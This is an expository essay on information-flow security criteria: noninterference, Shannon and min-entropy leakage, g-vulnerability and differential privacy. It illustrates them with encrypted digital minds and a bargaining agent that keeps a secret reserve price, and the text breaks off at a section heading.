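# Noninterference, leakage measures and declassification as criteria for what a private mind's outputs may reveal

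## What an encrypted mind still shows

Information-flow security is the branch of computer security that studies what outsiders can infer from a program's behavior, even when encryption and access controls stop them from reading its memory. A password checker, for example, doesn't let anyone read the stored password, but as Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification*, an attacker whose login fails still learns that the attempted password was wrong. The checker has to reveal this much to be useful. Researchers have proposed several conflicting formal criteria for how much inference of this kind a system may allow.

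The same question has come up for minds that run as software. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, argued in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025) that a conscious computation would stay conscious under such encryption, even after someone had destroyed the only key. Paul Christiano's earlier *Secure homes for digital people* (2021) addresses the more practical worry that a "digital person" may have to live on somebody else's hardware, where whoever controls the hardware could copy the code and run the copies in horrible conditions. Christiano's remedy is a cryptographic "home" that the hardware's owner can run but cannot inspect or tamper with.

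One comment under the post calls it a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction, and the expected slowdown supports that view. Christiano estimated that the strongest tool in the design would slow computation by a factor of about ten billion, though he hoped that cleverer combinations of techniques would greatly reduce the total. The design is still a good place to begin because it gives a mind about as much secrecy as anyone knows how to give, which makes it easy to see what an encrypted mind still reveals.

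### The controller, step by step

Christiano treats the person and the home as a single program that advances in steps. At step $t$ the program has a state $S_t$, which holds the person's memories and everything else about their condition at that moment. It receives an input, and a fixed circuit $C$ computes the next state and an output:

$$(S_{t+1}, \text{output}_t) = C(S_t, \text{input}_t)$$

The operator of the hardware never gets $S_t$ itself. The operator gets an encrypted and signed version of it, plus a second program, the controller, with a secret key inside. To move the person forward by one step, the operator feeds the controller the encrypted state and an input. The controller then

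1. checks the signature on the encrypted state, so that an operator who has edited it gets nothing that will run;
2. decrypts it to recover $S_t$;
3. applies $C$ to $S_t$ and the input;
4. encrypts and signs the new state $S_{t+1}$;
5. hands back the new encrypted state together with the output, which it leaves in the clear.

The operator holds the controller, and the controller holds the key, so the scheme needs a way to run a program without revealing its contents. Christiano uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code but keeps its behaviour. If two programs are the same size and do the same thing, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. According to the history in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), this notion remained viable after Barak and colleagues proved that a stronger one, black-box obfuscation, is impossible in general.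 Jain, Lin and Sahai later showed how to achieve the weaker notion from well-founded assumptions, though not efficiently. Christiano leaves the controller's security analysis as an exercise for the reader, and warns that doing so is hazardous in cryptography.

Even if the encryption works, the output can reveal information about the secret state. The output is a function of that state and the input, and the operator chose the input and can read the output. If the person would have answered differently in some other state, the operator knows that the person is not in that state. A stronger cipher would not prevent this, because the output leaves the controller unencrypted. Black-box obfuscation, had it been possible, would not have prevented it either, because it would have guaranteed only that the operator learns nothing beyond what the inputs and outputs reveal.

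A reader commenting on *Secure homes for digital people* worried that an attacker could train a model on a person's replies and use it to predict how that person would behave. The reader tentatively suggested passing every reply through a rephrasing module, so that many different internal states would produce similar replies.

Encrypting an output limits who can read it, but not what those readers can infer from it. Two digital people in secure homes could encrypt their conversation so that someone tapping the line would learn nothing from it. Each would still decrypt and read the other's messages, and could draw inferences from them.

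*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) separates input privacy from output privacy, using a letter as the example. The envelope gives input privacy because the postal service can deliver the letter without reading it. Output privacy depends on what the author wrote in the letter, because the recipient will open it.

The limit is easiest to see in secure multi-party computation, protocols that let several people compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose two colleagues use such a protocol to find their average salary. Even if the protocol is flawless, each can double the average and subtract their own salary to get the other's exactly. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, cite this as the trivial case and note that the designers of a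 pay-gap study in Boston recommended at least five contributors for this reason. Adding contributors reduces the disclosure but never eliminates it. *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) observes that when the inputs are non-negative numbers, a sum of zero reveals all of them.

In *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations*, Ah-Fat and Huth (2018) point out that no protocol for computing a function can prevent the inferences that the function's own output allows. Anyone who wants to allow fewer inferences has to compute a different function and accept some inaccuracy. They consider this reasonable for statistics or financial audits but hardly tolerable for a vote count. I think it would be even harder to accept in a private mind if people deal with it for its replies, because it would have to change those replies to reveal less.

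### Code, state and view

How much an observer can infer depends on whether they have the system's code, its state, or only a view of its run. The code, $C$ in Christiano's notation, is the rule that turns states and inputs into outputs. The state is what the code works on at a given moment. The view is everything the observer sees of a run, namely the inputs, the outputs and, if the model includes it, the timing. An observer with both the code and the state doesn't need to infer anything, since they can run a copy and look. An observer with only the view has to guess at both the code and the state, roughly as people do when they get to know one another.

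The formal criteria assume an observer who knows the code and sees the view but cannot read the state. The secret state is called "high" and the view "low". Assuming that the observer knows the code is pessimistic about Christiano's design, where the obfuscation also covers $C$. But Christiano remarks that a digital person would not much mind outsiders learning that the computer is simulating a brain, and would mind a great deal if they learned the state of that brain. The assumption is also practical, because many copies of a system may share the same code, and a guarantee that relies on hiding it fails for all of them once one copy leaks.

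The operator also holds the encrypted state, which can be left out of the operator's view only if the cipher is secure. Lattice problems are a leading foundation for ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with a certain algebraic structure, along with results that strengthen the case for lattices without that structure. The attack is far beyond practical reach for now. If the cipher failed, the operator could read the state directly, but the operator can draw inferences from the outputs whether or not the cipher is secure.

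### A seller with a secret price

For example, a bargaining agent is selling one item and has a secret reserve price, the lowest it will take, which is a whole number from 1 to 8. The buyer considers all eight equally likely. The agent accepts any offer at or above its reserve price and refuses any lower offer, and the buyer knows this rule. The rule is the code, the reserve price is the secret state, and the buyer's view consists of the offers and the replies.

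Language models already bargain under similar conditions. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a buyer and a seller each have a reserve price hidden from the other and negotiate in rounds of messages and formal offers. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the buyer is instructed to infer the other side's hidden characteristics from its prices and language, and never to reveal its own limit. Revealing the limit costs an agent money in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), because the simulated counterparty then offers exactly that amount and will not move. This counterparty is deliberately harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know.

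If the buyer offers 4 and the agent accepts, its reserve price is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If it refuses, the price is 5, 6, 7 or 8. Either reply halves the possibilities, and would do so even if the price were inside Christiano's controller. After a refusal, the buyer might offer 6. A second refusal leaves 7 and 8, and an offer of 7 then shows which is the price. A more patient buyer could start at 1 and raise the offer by 1 each time, buying the item at exactly the reserve price.

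Not every offer is informative. The agent accepts an offer of 8 whatever its reserve price, so the buyer learns nothing from the reply.

Two secrets are indistinguishable if they give the observer the same view. Indistinguishability partitions the possible secrets into non-overlapping groups that together cover every case. An offer of 4 produces the partition {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}. After the reply, the buyer knows which group contains the true price but cannot tell the prices in that group apart.

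In *Gradual Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007) define an attacker's knowledge as the set of initial memories that could have led to the outputs the attacker saw. Their example is a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. If the total is 10, the attacker's knowledge is the set of pairs that add up to 10, such as 1 and 9 or 2 and 8. Under this definition, a larger set means that the attacker knows less.

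They also prove that this set can never grow as more outputs arrive, because any secret consistent with the first five outputs must also be consistent with the first four. Replies that each look harmless can therefore narrow down the seller's secret together, and no later reply can undo what an earlier one revealed. However, the result concerns the secret as it stood at the start. In 30% of the situations in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, the agent's principal tightens the limit at the third turn, so a buyer who had worked out the old limit would no longer know the current one.

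Partitions also let us compare disclosures. One disclosure reveals at least as much as another if each of its groups fits inside a single group of the other. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) describes the resulting order, known as the lattice of information. It ranges from a single group containing all secrets, where the observer learns nothing, to a separate group for each secret.

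Many pairs of disclosures fall under neither heading. Sabelfeld and Sands use the example of a system that reveals only whether a secret number is odd or even. For the seller, that would give the groups {1, 3, 5, 7} and {2, 4, 6, 8}. These are the same size as the groups from an offer of 4, and neither partition refines the other. But a buyer deciding what to offer next would much rather know whether the price is above 4 than whether it is odd. Counting the remaining possibilities misses this difference because it ignores which possibilities they are.

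When an agent replies partly at random, two secrets count as indistinguishable if they give the same distribution of views. A single reply may make some prices more likely without ruling any out.

A partition describes what the buyer can learn, but the criteria differ on what the seller should let the buyer learn. Noninterference requires that the buyer's view not depend on the secret at all. Quantitative information flow measures how much the view improves the buyer's knowledge, so that a designer can set a limit. Declassification lets a designer release named facts, such as whether the reserve price is at most 4, and nothing more. Opacity requires only that the buyer never become certain of some chosen fact, such as that the price is exactly 7, however strongly they suspect it.

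## Making outputs independent of the secret (noninterference)

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed noninterference when most security policies were access rules, such as a ban on reading files above one's clearance. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, later explained that access rules describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where that mechanism is inadequate, and that it is easy to build a system that follows the rules literally but is plainly insecure. Noninterference restricts only what users can see and leaves the choice of mechanism open.

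### Deleting the secret user's commands

Goguen and Meseguer model a system as a machine with a set of users, a set of states and a fixed starting state. Whenever a user issues a command, the machine moves to a new state, and the state determines what each user sees. A history $w$ is a sequence of commands, each labeled with the user who issued it. Write $\text{out}_u(w)$ for what user $u$ sees after the machine has run through $w$ from the start, and $P_G(w)$ for the same history with every command from a group of users $G$ deleted. The group $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if

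$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u(P_G(w))$$

for every history $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$. In the simplest case $G$ is one secret user, High, and $G'$ is one public user, Low. If Low sees the same thing whether or not High did anything, Low can't learn what High did.

Suppose High and Low both save notes on one machine, and Low's screen shows how many notes Low has saved. In one design, each has a separate store with room for three notes. Deleting High's commands never changes Low's count, so this design satisfies noninterference.

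In another design, High and Low share a single store with room for three notes, and the machine ignores any attempt to save once the store is full. If High saves twice and then Low saves twice, Low's first note fills the store, so Low's screen shows 1. Without High's commands it would show 2. The machine fails noninterference, even though it never shows Low any of High's notes. Testing can easily miss this failure, because every history of three commands or fewer passes.

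The definition can have odd consequences. Goguen and Meseguer consider a case where the commands that create, change or delete a certain file must not interfere with some user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must keep reporting to that user that it doesn't exist, even after somebody creates it.

Testing a system by deleting commands covers only secrets that arrive as commands. Purdue University's *Noninterference* lecture slides list this among the model's implicit assumptions, along with a starting state that contains nothing sensitive. The bargaining agent meets these assumptions if its principal sets the reserve price by a command at the outset. But McLean points out in *Security Models and Information Flow* that some systems generate their own secrets. A machine that turns public seeds into secret cryptographic keys has no secret input to delete, so it would pass the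 test even if it sent every key over a public channel. McLean proposes treating the key-generating program itself as a secret input.

### Checking one step at a time

Even the small note-saving machine has infinitely many histories, so nobody can check them one by one. Goguen and Meseguer (1984), in *Unwinding and Inference Control*, introduced a technique called unwinding that replaces the claim about histories with conditions on single steps. In Rushby's version, the person doing the proof first decides which pairs of states should count as looking the same to Low, and then checks that

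1. two states that look the same to Low give Low the same output;
2. a command from High always leads to a state that looks the same to Low as the one before it;
3. if two states look the same to Low, they still do after Low issues the same command in both.

With separate stores, two states look the same to Low if Low has the same number of notes in each. All three conditions then hold, because the screen shows the same number in both states, High's saving doesn't change that number, and Low's saving changes it in the same way in both.

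Young's *Proof of Non-Interference Unwinding Theorem* shows why these conditions are enough. It compares two runs from the same starting state, one on the full history and one on the purged history. When the next command is High's, only the full run executes it, and by the second condition the two states still look the same to Low. When the command is Low's, both runs execute it, and the third condition preserves this match. The runs therefore end in states that look the same to Low, however long the history is, and by the first condition Low sees the same output.

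With the shared store, the third condition fails. Low sees a count of 0 whether the store is empty or holds three of High's notes, but if Low then saves a note, the count becomes 1 in the first case and stays at 0 in the second. Such a failure can sometimes be fixed by choosing different pairs of states, but not here, because the theorem would then prove that an insecure machine is secure. For the standard policy, which lets information flow only upward through clearance levels, Goguen and Meseguer showed that their unwinding condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

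Researchers have written computer-checked proofs of this general kind for real systems. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) lists work on an Infineon chip, a model of the KVM hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) and the operating-system kernel seL4. The seL4 proof concerns intransitive noninterference, which allows information to flow only through specified channels.

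### Programs and chance

Later work mostly applies the idea to programs, where the secret sits in memory from the start and there may be no secret commands to delete. Askarov, Hedin and Sabelfeld (2008), in *Cryptographically-Masked Flows*, give the typical form. Take any two starting memories that agree on their public part, and run the program $P$ on both. The results must also agree on their public part:

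$$m_1 =_L m_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P(m_1) =_L P(m_2)$$

In terms of partitions, all secrets must fall into a single group once the public input is fixed. *Wanilla* (2025) uses a definition of this form to analyze WebAssembly, a low-level code format. The definition compares two runs, so an observer cannot confirm that it holds by watching only one.

A program satisfies noninterference if its output doesn't vary with the secret, however the program is written. A program that replies 1 if the reserve price is above 4 and 0 otherwise fails, even though it never copies the price. A program that subtracts the price from itself and publishes the result uses the price directly, but it passes because the result is always 0.

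*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) gives a probabilistic definition alongside the deterministic one, for systems that make random choices. Inputs that differ only in their secret part must give the same distribution of public outputs. A seller that tosses a coin over every offer meets this definition, since its reserve price doesn't affect its replies. A seller would violate it by following its usual rule nine times out of ten and doing the opposite otherwise. If the buyer offers 4 and this seller accepts, the buyer can't rule out any of the eight prices, but the buyer's probability that the price is at most 4 rises from 50% to 90%.

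### When nobody knows the probabilities

The 1982 definition assumes that a history determines what each user sees, which isn't true of many systems. The result may depend on which of two processes runs first, or the specification may leave a choice open, and often nobody can assign probabilities to the alternatives. Researchers therefore looked for definitions based only on what is possible.

Sutherland's nondeducibility is one of these. *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2008) uses a version that requires every sequence of High's actions to be compatible with every view Low might have. This can allow an obvious leak. For example, suppose a machine has a button for Low. When Low presses it, the machine may print "High has done nothing yet", if that is true, or it may print nothing. Low learns something about High from the message. But High could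 still do anything afterwards, so the message rules out no complete sequence of High's actions, and nondeducibility holds.

McCullough's generalized noninterference catches this case because it takes into account where High's inputs fall in the run. If we insert or delete High's inputs anywhere in a possible run, there must be another possible run with the altered inputs in which everything Low does and sees is the same, although High's outputs may differ. The machine fails this test because it can no longer print its message if High does something before Low presses the button.

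The definition still has a serious gap, which McLean shows with a machine that prints for Low either High's earlier input or a random string. The random string could be anything, so Low could see any output no matter what High typed, and the machine satisfies the definition. Suppose the seller did this with its reserve price, printing the true price half the time and a random number from 1 to 8 otherwise. A buyer who read "6" would raise their estimate of the probability that the price is 6 from 12.5% to about 56%. This seller also satisfies nondeducibility. Probabilistic noninterference rules it out, but only because the example supplies the probabilities.

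Nondeducibility can also be too strict. In another of McLean's examples, Low enters a number, the machine shows it to High, and High must enter a different one. Information flows only from Low to High, which is allowed. But Low knows one number that High didn't enter, so the system violates nondeducibility. McLean traces the problem to the definition's symmetry. If a Low value rules out a High value, then the High value also rules out the Low value, and the definition doesn't distinguish which of them influenced the other.

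Wittbold and Johnson raised a different worry, that High might want to leak information. Suppose the machine shows High a random bit, High then enters a bit, and Low sees 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. Either result is compatible with either entry, so nondeducibility holds. But High sees the random bit before choosing an entry, and so can control which result Low sees. Wittbold and Johnson's stronger condition, nondeducibility on strategies, accounts for how High chooses inputs. Halpern and Petride, in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, formulate it as requiring that every view Low can have remain possible under every strategy High might follow. The extra strength matters if the secret's owner, or software acting for the owner, might be working with the observer, but much less if High only wants privacy.

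### What the designer does not need to know

The best argument for noninterference, in its original or probabilistic form, is how little a designer has to assume about the observer. Let $P(s)$ be the observer's prior probability for a secret $s$, and $P(v \mid s)$ the probability of a view $v$ if $s$ is the secret. After seeing $v$, the observer's posterior probability is

$$P(s \mid v) = \frac{P(v \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(v \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

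If $P(v \mid s)$ is the same for every secret, it cancels in Bayes' rule and the posterior equals the prior, whatever the prior was. The buyer may have started out thinking all eight prices were equally likely, or may have heard from a former employee that the price is 5 or 6. In either case the buyer learns nothing more about the price from the seller's replies, so the designer doesn't have to guess what the buyer had heard.

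The designer also doesn't have to decide which inferences would do harm, since the view supports none of them. The observer's computing power is irrelevant because a view that satisfies noninterference contains no information about the secret. A ciphertext does contain such information, and although it is hard to extract, a faster computer or a new algorithm might extract it. Noninterference covers only the outputs that the model includes, but for those outputs it is hard to see how a guarantee could be stronger.

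### What it forbids

The bargaining agent fails as soon as any reply depends on its price, as its reply to an offer of 4 does.

The seller could comply, but it would lose sales. Its reply to any given offer would have to be the same for all eight possible reserve prices. If it must also never sell below its reserve price, it has to refuse every offer under 8, because the reserve price might be 8, and can accept only an offer of 8. A buyer who offers 6 would get the item from the ordinary agent in six cases out of eight, but never from the compliant one.

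A password checker can't satisfy noninterference and still do its job. It fails the criterion just as a program that prints the password on the screen does, although an attacker learns almost nothing from a wrong guess at a long password.

Even ordinary operating systems have this problem. McLean judges noninterference too strong for most systems because their operators tolerate some influence of secret activity on public messages, such as messages about available storage. Removing all of that influence might slow the system more than they would accept, so they may allow the flow and monitor it. The shared note store is a small example of this.

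Goguen and Meseguer define a policy as a list of assertions about particular users and commands, so a designer can let some information through by omitting an assertion. But they say that their approach doesn't address what people infer from information they are authorized to have. If a designer exempts the seller's replies, noninterference puts no limit on what the buyer works out from them.

### Ciphertexts

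Askarov and colleagues note that the usual definitions of noninterference reject any program that publishes an encrypted output, because that output depends on the message and the key, both of which are secret. Christiano's controller would fail for this reason if the operator's view included the encrypted state the controller returns at every step. The probabilistic form does accept a one-time pad, which uses a fresh random key as long as the message and gives every message the same distribution of ciphertexts. Ordinary ciphers reuse short keys and don't have this property.

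Askarov and colleagues show that treating all ciphertexts as alike to Low, while leaving the rest of the definition unchanged, can miss a real leak. Their example program encrypts a value and publishes the result. It then publishes either a new encryption of the same value, if a secret bit is 1, or a copy of the first ciphertext, if the bit is 0. Good encryption is randomized, so a second encryption of the same value normally looks different from the first. Anyone can read the secret bit by checking whether the two published strings are identical, without decrypting them. Askarov and colleagues therefore count only some pairs of ciphertexts as alike, and require that each public result possible under one secret have a matching result under any other.

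The processor design in *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) treats all ciphertexts as equivalent but avoids this leak. When it uses a secret bit to choose between two encrypted values, it re-encrypts the chosen value with fresh random bits, so the result has only a negligible chance of matching an earlier ciphertext.

A more general reply is to limit the observer's computing power. *Computationally Secure Information Flow* (Laud, 2002) defines a program as secure if its public outputs are computationally independent of its secret inputs, meaning roughly that no feasible computation can find a connection between them. *Computational Probabilistic Non-Interference* (Backes and Pfitzmann, 2005) develops a version for systems that keep interacting with their users. Backes and Pfitzmann explain that some such limit is unavoidable because an adversary with unlimited computing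 power can break any public-key cipher by encrypting every possible message in every possible way and comparing the results with the ciphertext. Even a limited adversary might succeed by luck after trying a few.

In outline, a computational definition considers every test $D$ that an observer could run on a view in a feasible amount of time, and requires for any two secrets $s$ and $s'$ that

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\text{view}_s) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{view}_{s'}) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon(k)$$

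Here $k$ is a security parameter, such as the length of the key. "Feasible" means that running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $k$, and $\varepsilon(k)$ must shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial. Probabilistic noninterference is the special case with no limit on $D$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to zero. Backes and Pfitzmann's definition allows proofs by reduction, which show that any way of violating noninterference would also give a way of breaking the underlying cipher.

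This answers the objection about ciphertexts but loses one of the criterion's main attractions, because the guarantee now depends on what the observer can compute and fails if somebody breaks the cipher. It also doesn't help with the bargaining agent or the password checker, because an observer needs hardly any computation to tell a yes from a no.

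## Measuring how much an observer learns (quantitative information flow)

Unlike noninterference, quantitative information flow distinguishes a password checker from a program that prints the password. It measures a system's leakage, which is how much the observer's view improves their knowledge of the secret. A system that satisfies noninterference has zero leakage, and a designer can decide how much more to allow. But researchers have proposed many measures of leakage, and these sometimes rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

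### The table behind the measures

All of these measures start from a table with one row for each secret and one column for each view. The cell in row $s$ and column $v$ holds $P(v \mid s)$, the probability of view $v$ if the secret is $s$, so each row adds up to 1. Information theorists call such a table a channel.

For an offer of 4, the bargaining agent's table has two columns, "accept" and "refuse". Rows 1 to 4 have a 1 under "accept" and a 0 under "refuse", and rows 5 to 8 have the reverse. If the agent answers this offer truthfully three times in four, each 1 becomes 3/4 and each 0 becomes 1/4. Noninterference requires all eight rows to be the same.

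The observer knows the code and therefore the table. For each view, the observer can use Bayes' rule to combine the table with a prior and get a posterior. A leakage measure compares these posteriors with the prior.

### Two ways of counting bits

The older measure uses Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s P(s)\log_2 P(s)$$

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, interpret it as the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer needs to find the secret, if each question splits the remaining probability as evenly as possible. Eight equally likely prices take three questions, so the buyer starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. Shannon leakage, also called mutual information, is the entropy before the view minus the average entropy after it:

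$$H(S) - \sum_v P(v)\,H(S \mid v)$$

Whether the agent accepts or refuses an offer of 4, four equally likely prices remain. This reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the reply leaks 1 bit. The agent accepts an offer of 1 only one time in eight. Acceptance leaves no uncertainty, and refusal leaves seven equally likely prices, or 2.807 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 of 2.807, or 2.456 bits, so the reply leaks 0.544 bits.

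Min-entropy leakage depends instead on the observer's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try, which is the vulnerability. Before the view, the best guess is the likeliest secret, so $V(S) = \max_s P(s)$. Afterwards the observer picks the likeliest secret given the view, and the average chance of success is

$$V(S \mid \text{view}) = \sum_v \max_s P(v \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

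$$\log_2 \frac{V(S \mid \text{view})}{V(S)}$$

Before making an offer, the buyer has a one in eight chance of guessing the reserve price. The reply to an offer of 4 doubles that chance to one in four, so it leaks 1 bit. The reply to an offer of 1 also leaks 1 bit. One time in eight, the buyer hears "accept" and knows the reserve price for certain. Otherwise the buyer has a one in seven chance of guessing it, so the overall chance is also one in four.

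The noisy reply to an offer of 4 raises the chance from 2/16 to 3/16. This is a factor of 1.5, so the reply leaks 0.585 bits. Its Shannon leakage is only 0.189 bits, because a buyer who is 75% sure which half of the range contains the price still has 0.811 bits of uncertainty about which half it is.

### Smith's two programs

Early work mostly used Shannon's measure. Geoffrey Smith argued in 2009 that it gives poor guarantees against an attacker who gets one guess, and Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduces the argument. Smith takes a secret $8k$-bit number, with every value equally likely, and compares two programs. The first outputs the whole number if it is a multiple of 8, and 1 otherwise. The second always outputs the last $k+1$ bits.

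Both programs are deterministic, so the Shannon leakage is simply the entropy of the output. The first program publishes 1 seven times in eight, and the remaining eighth of the probability is spread evenly over the multiples of 8. Its leakage is therefore

$$\frac{7}{8}\log_2\frac{8}{7} + \frac{1}{8}\cdot 8k \approx k + 0.169$$

The second program leaks $k+1$ bits, so it looks slightly worse. For a 64-bit secret, where $k$ is 8, the figures are 8.169 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

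An attacker would much rather see the first program's output, which reveals the entire secret one time in eight. The second program always leaves 55 bits unknown, so a guess succeeds about once in 36 quadrillion attempts. Min-entropy leakage reflects this difference, at about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

Fano's inequality uses the remaining Shannon entropy to give a lower bound on how often a guess at the secret fails, but Smith shows that this bound can be weak. If a program publishes the last five bits of a 32-bit secret, the inequality guarantees only that a guess fails at least 81% of the time, when it actually fails more than 99.999999% of the time.

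Smith also proved that when all secrets are equally likely, the min-entropy leakage of a deterministic program is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. This makes the measure easy to calculate but crude. By this measure, a third program that publishes everything except the secret's last three bits leaks almost exactly as much as the first. The third program always narrows the secret to eight values but never reveals it completely, while the first usually reveals very little. Which is worse depends on what the attacker can do with eight candidates.

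### What a guess is worth

To take account of the observer's aims, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced a score $g(w, s)$ for taking action $w$ when the secret is $s$. The observer chooses the action with the highest expected score, which gives the g-vulnerability:

$$V_g(S) = \max_w \sum_s P(s)\,g(w, s)$$

The posterior version averages the same quantity over views. Scoring 1 for guessing the exact secret and 0 for any other guess gives ordinary vulnerability. Other scoring rules can give credit for a near miss, a correct guess at part of the secret, or success within several tries.

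Profit is the natural score for a buyer. Suppose the item is worth 8 to the buyer, who learns something about the reserve price and then makes one final offer. If the agent accepts an offer of $w$, the buyer gains $8 - w$; otherwise the buyer gains nothing. With no information, the best offer is 4, which succeeds half the time and gives an expected profit of 2. The table compares several things the buyer might learn first, treating the earlier offers as non-binding inquiries.

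| What the buyer learns first | Shannon leakage (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Buyer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Noisy reply to an offer of 4 | 0.189 | 0.585 | 2.16 |
| Whether the price is odd or even | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Reply to an offer of 1 | 0.544 | 1 | 2.38 |
| Reply to an offer of 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| The exact price | 3 | 3 | 3.50 |

Learning whether the price is above 4 adds twice as much to the buyer's profit as learning whether it is odd, though the leakage is the same on both standard measures. The reply to an offer of 1 leaks little more than half as much by Shannon's measure as whether the price is odd, but this buyer should still prefer to learn the reply.

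Leakage can be scored in many ways. In 2019, Alvim and colleagues examined which properties a sensible measure should have. Monotonicity means that seeing the view never lowers vulnerability on average. The data-processing inequality means that further processing of the view, without consulting the secret, never raises vulnerability. Convexity means that an observer who learns which of two priors applies does at least as well, on average, as one who knows only their mixture.

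If posterior vulnerability is an average over views, these three properties are equivalent. The continuous, convex vulnerability functions are exactly the g-vulnerabilities, so anyone who accepts the axioms only has to choose what the observer wants. The second property implies that the rephrasing module a reader suggested for Christiano's digital people can't increase the average leakage by any of these measures, provided the module doesn't look at the secret state itself.

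Vulnerabilities can also be compared by ratio or by difference. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a database of random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and a program that reveals one user's password. For an attacker who wants the entire database, the chance of success rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$. For an attacker who wants any one password, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The ratio is 1,024, or 10 bits, in both cases, even though the first increase is negligible and the second is disastrous.

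Differences have the opposite weakness. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is the same size as a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, though the first seems far more significant. It is safest to know both the starting chance and the number of bits.

### The worst prior

Leakage depends on what the observer believed beforehand. A buyer who assigns probability one half to a price of 1 learns one Shannon bit from an offer of 1, rather than 0.544 bits. Capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest leakage over all priors.

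For min-entropy leakage, capacity is easy to compute from the table. It is the logarithm of the sum of the columns' largest entries. For a truthful reply to an offer of 4, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so the capacity is 1 bit. For the noisy reply, the sum is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, so the capacity is 0.585 bits. For any deterministic system, the sum is the number of possible views. A language model has too many possible messages for anyone to write out its table, so measures for such agents have to rely on estimates.

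By the Miracle Theorem, this capacity is also an upper bound on g-leakage for every prior and every gain function that gives no negative scores. A truthful yes-or-no reply can therefore at most double the expected gain of any observer with such a gain function, whatever they believed beforehand. In the profit example, the reply to an offer of 4 raises the buyer's expected gain by only a quarter.

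The limit also applies to secrets the system never handles. Suppose an owner who badly needs cash tends to set a low reserve price. A reply then carries some information about the owner's finances, although the agent has no record of them. Alvim and colleagues prove in their work on capacities that this indirect leakage can't exceed the channel's capacity, however strongly the finances and the reserve price are correlated.

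### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a related guarantee that originated in work on statistical databases. It adds random noise to answers so that no one person's data has much effect on them. As Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, define it for a finite set of outputs, a mechanism satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for every output $z$ and every two databases $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person's data,

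$$P(z \mid x) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(z \mid x')$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. The local version, which Google, Apple and Microsoft have used to collect data from users' devices, applies the same inequality to every pair of values that one user might hold.

The noisy bargaining agent satisfies the local version. It replies "accept" to an offer of 4 with probability 3/4 if its price is low and 1/4 if its price is high. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. One reply can at most triple a buyer's odds that the price is in a particular half of the range, whatever those odds were beforehand.

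For a person whose data could take $v$ equally likely values, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues prove that differential privacy limits min-entropy leakage to

$$\log_2 \frac{v\,e^{\varepsilon}}{v - 1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

If the secret is only whether the price is above 4, then $v$ is 2. With $\varepsilon$ equal to $\ln 3$, the limit is $\log_2 1.5$, or 0.585 bits, and the noisy reply leaks exactly that much.

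With all eight prices as possible secrets, the limit rises to 1.26 bits. An agent could reach it by announcing its true price with probability 3/10 and each of the other seven with probability 1/10. Both agents have the same $\varepsilon$, but the second leaks more than twice as much. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) compares seven local protocols and finds that some of those researchers had considered optimal either leak more than others to every possible attacker or can't be ranked against them.

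Low leakage does not imply differential privacy. A truthful "accept" leaks only 1 bit, but no finite $\varepsilon$ allows it, because it is certain when the reserve price is low and impossible when the price is high. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) proves that leakage can approach zero while $\varepsilon$ goes to infinity. For example, an agent that prints its reserve price once in a million runs and otherwise prints nothing leaks about 0.00001 bits by min-entropy. Its $\varepsilon$ is infinite because it can print 7 only if the price is 7.

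Adding noise works better for a large survey than for an agent selling something. The survey's errors mostly cancel out, so its totals remain useful, but the noisy agent makes bad deals. If the agent's reserve price is 6, it sells for 4 a quarter of the time.

### Several offers in a row

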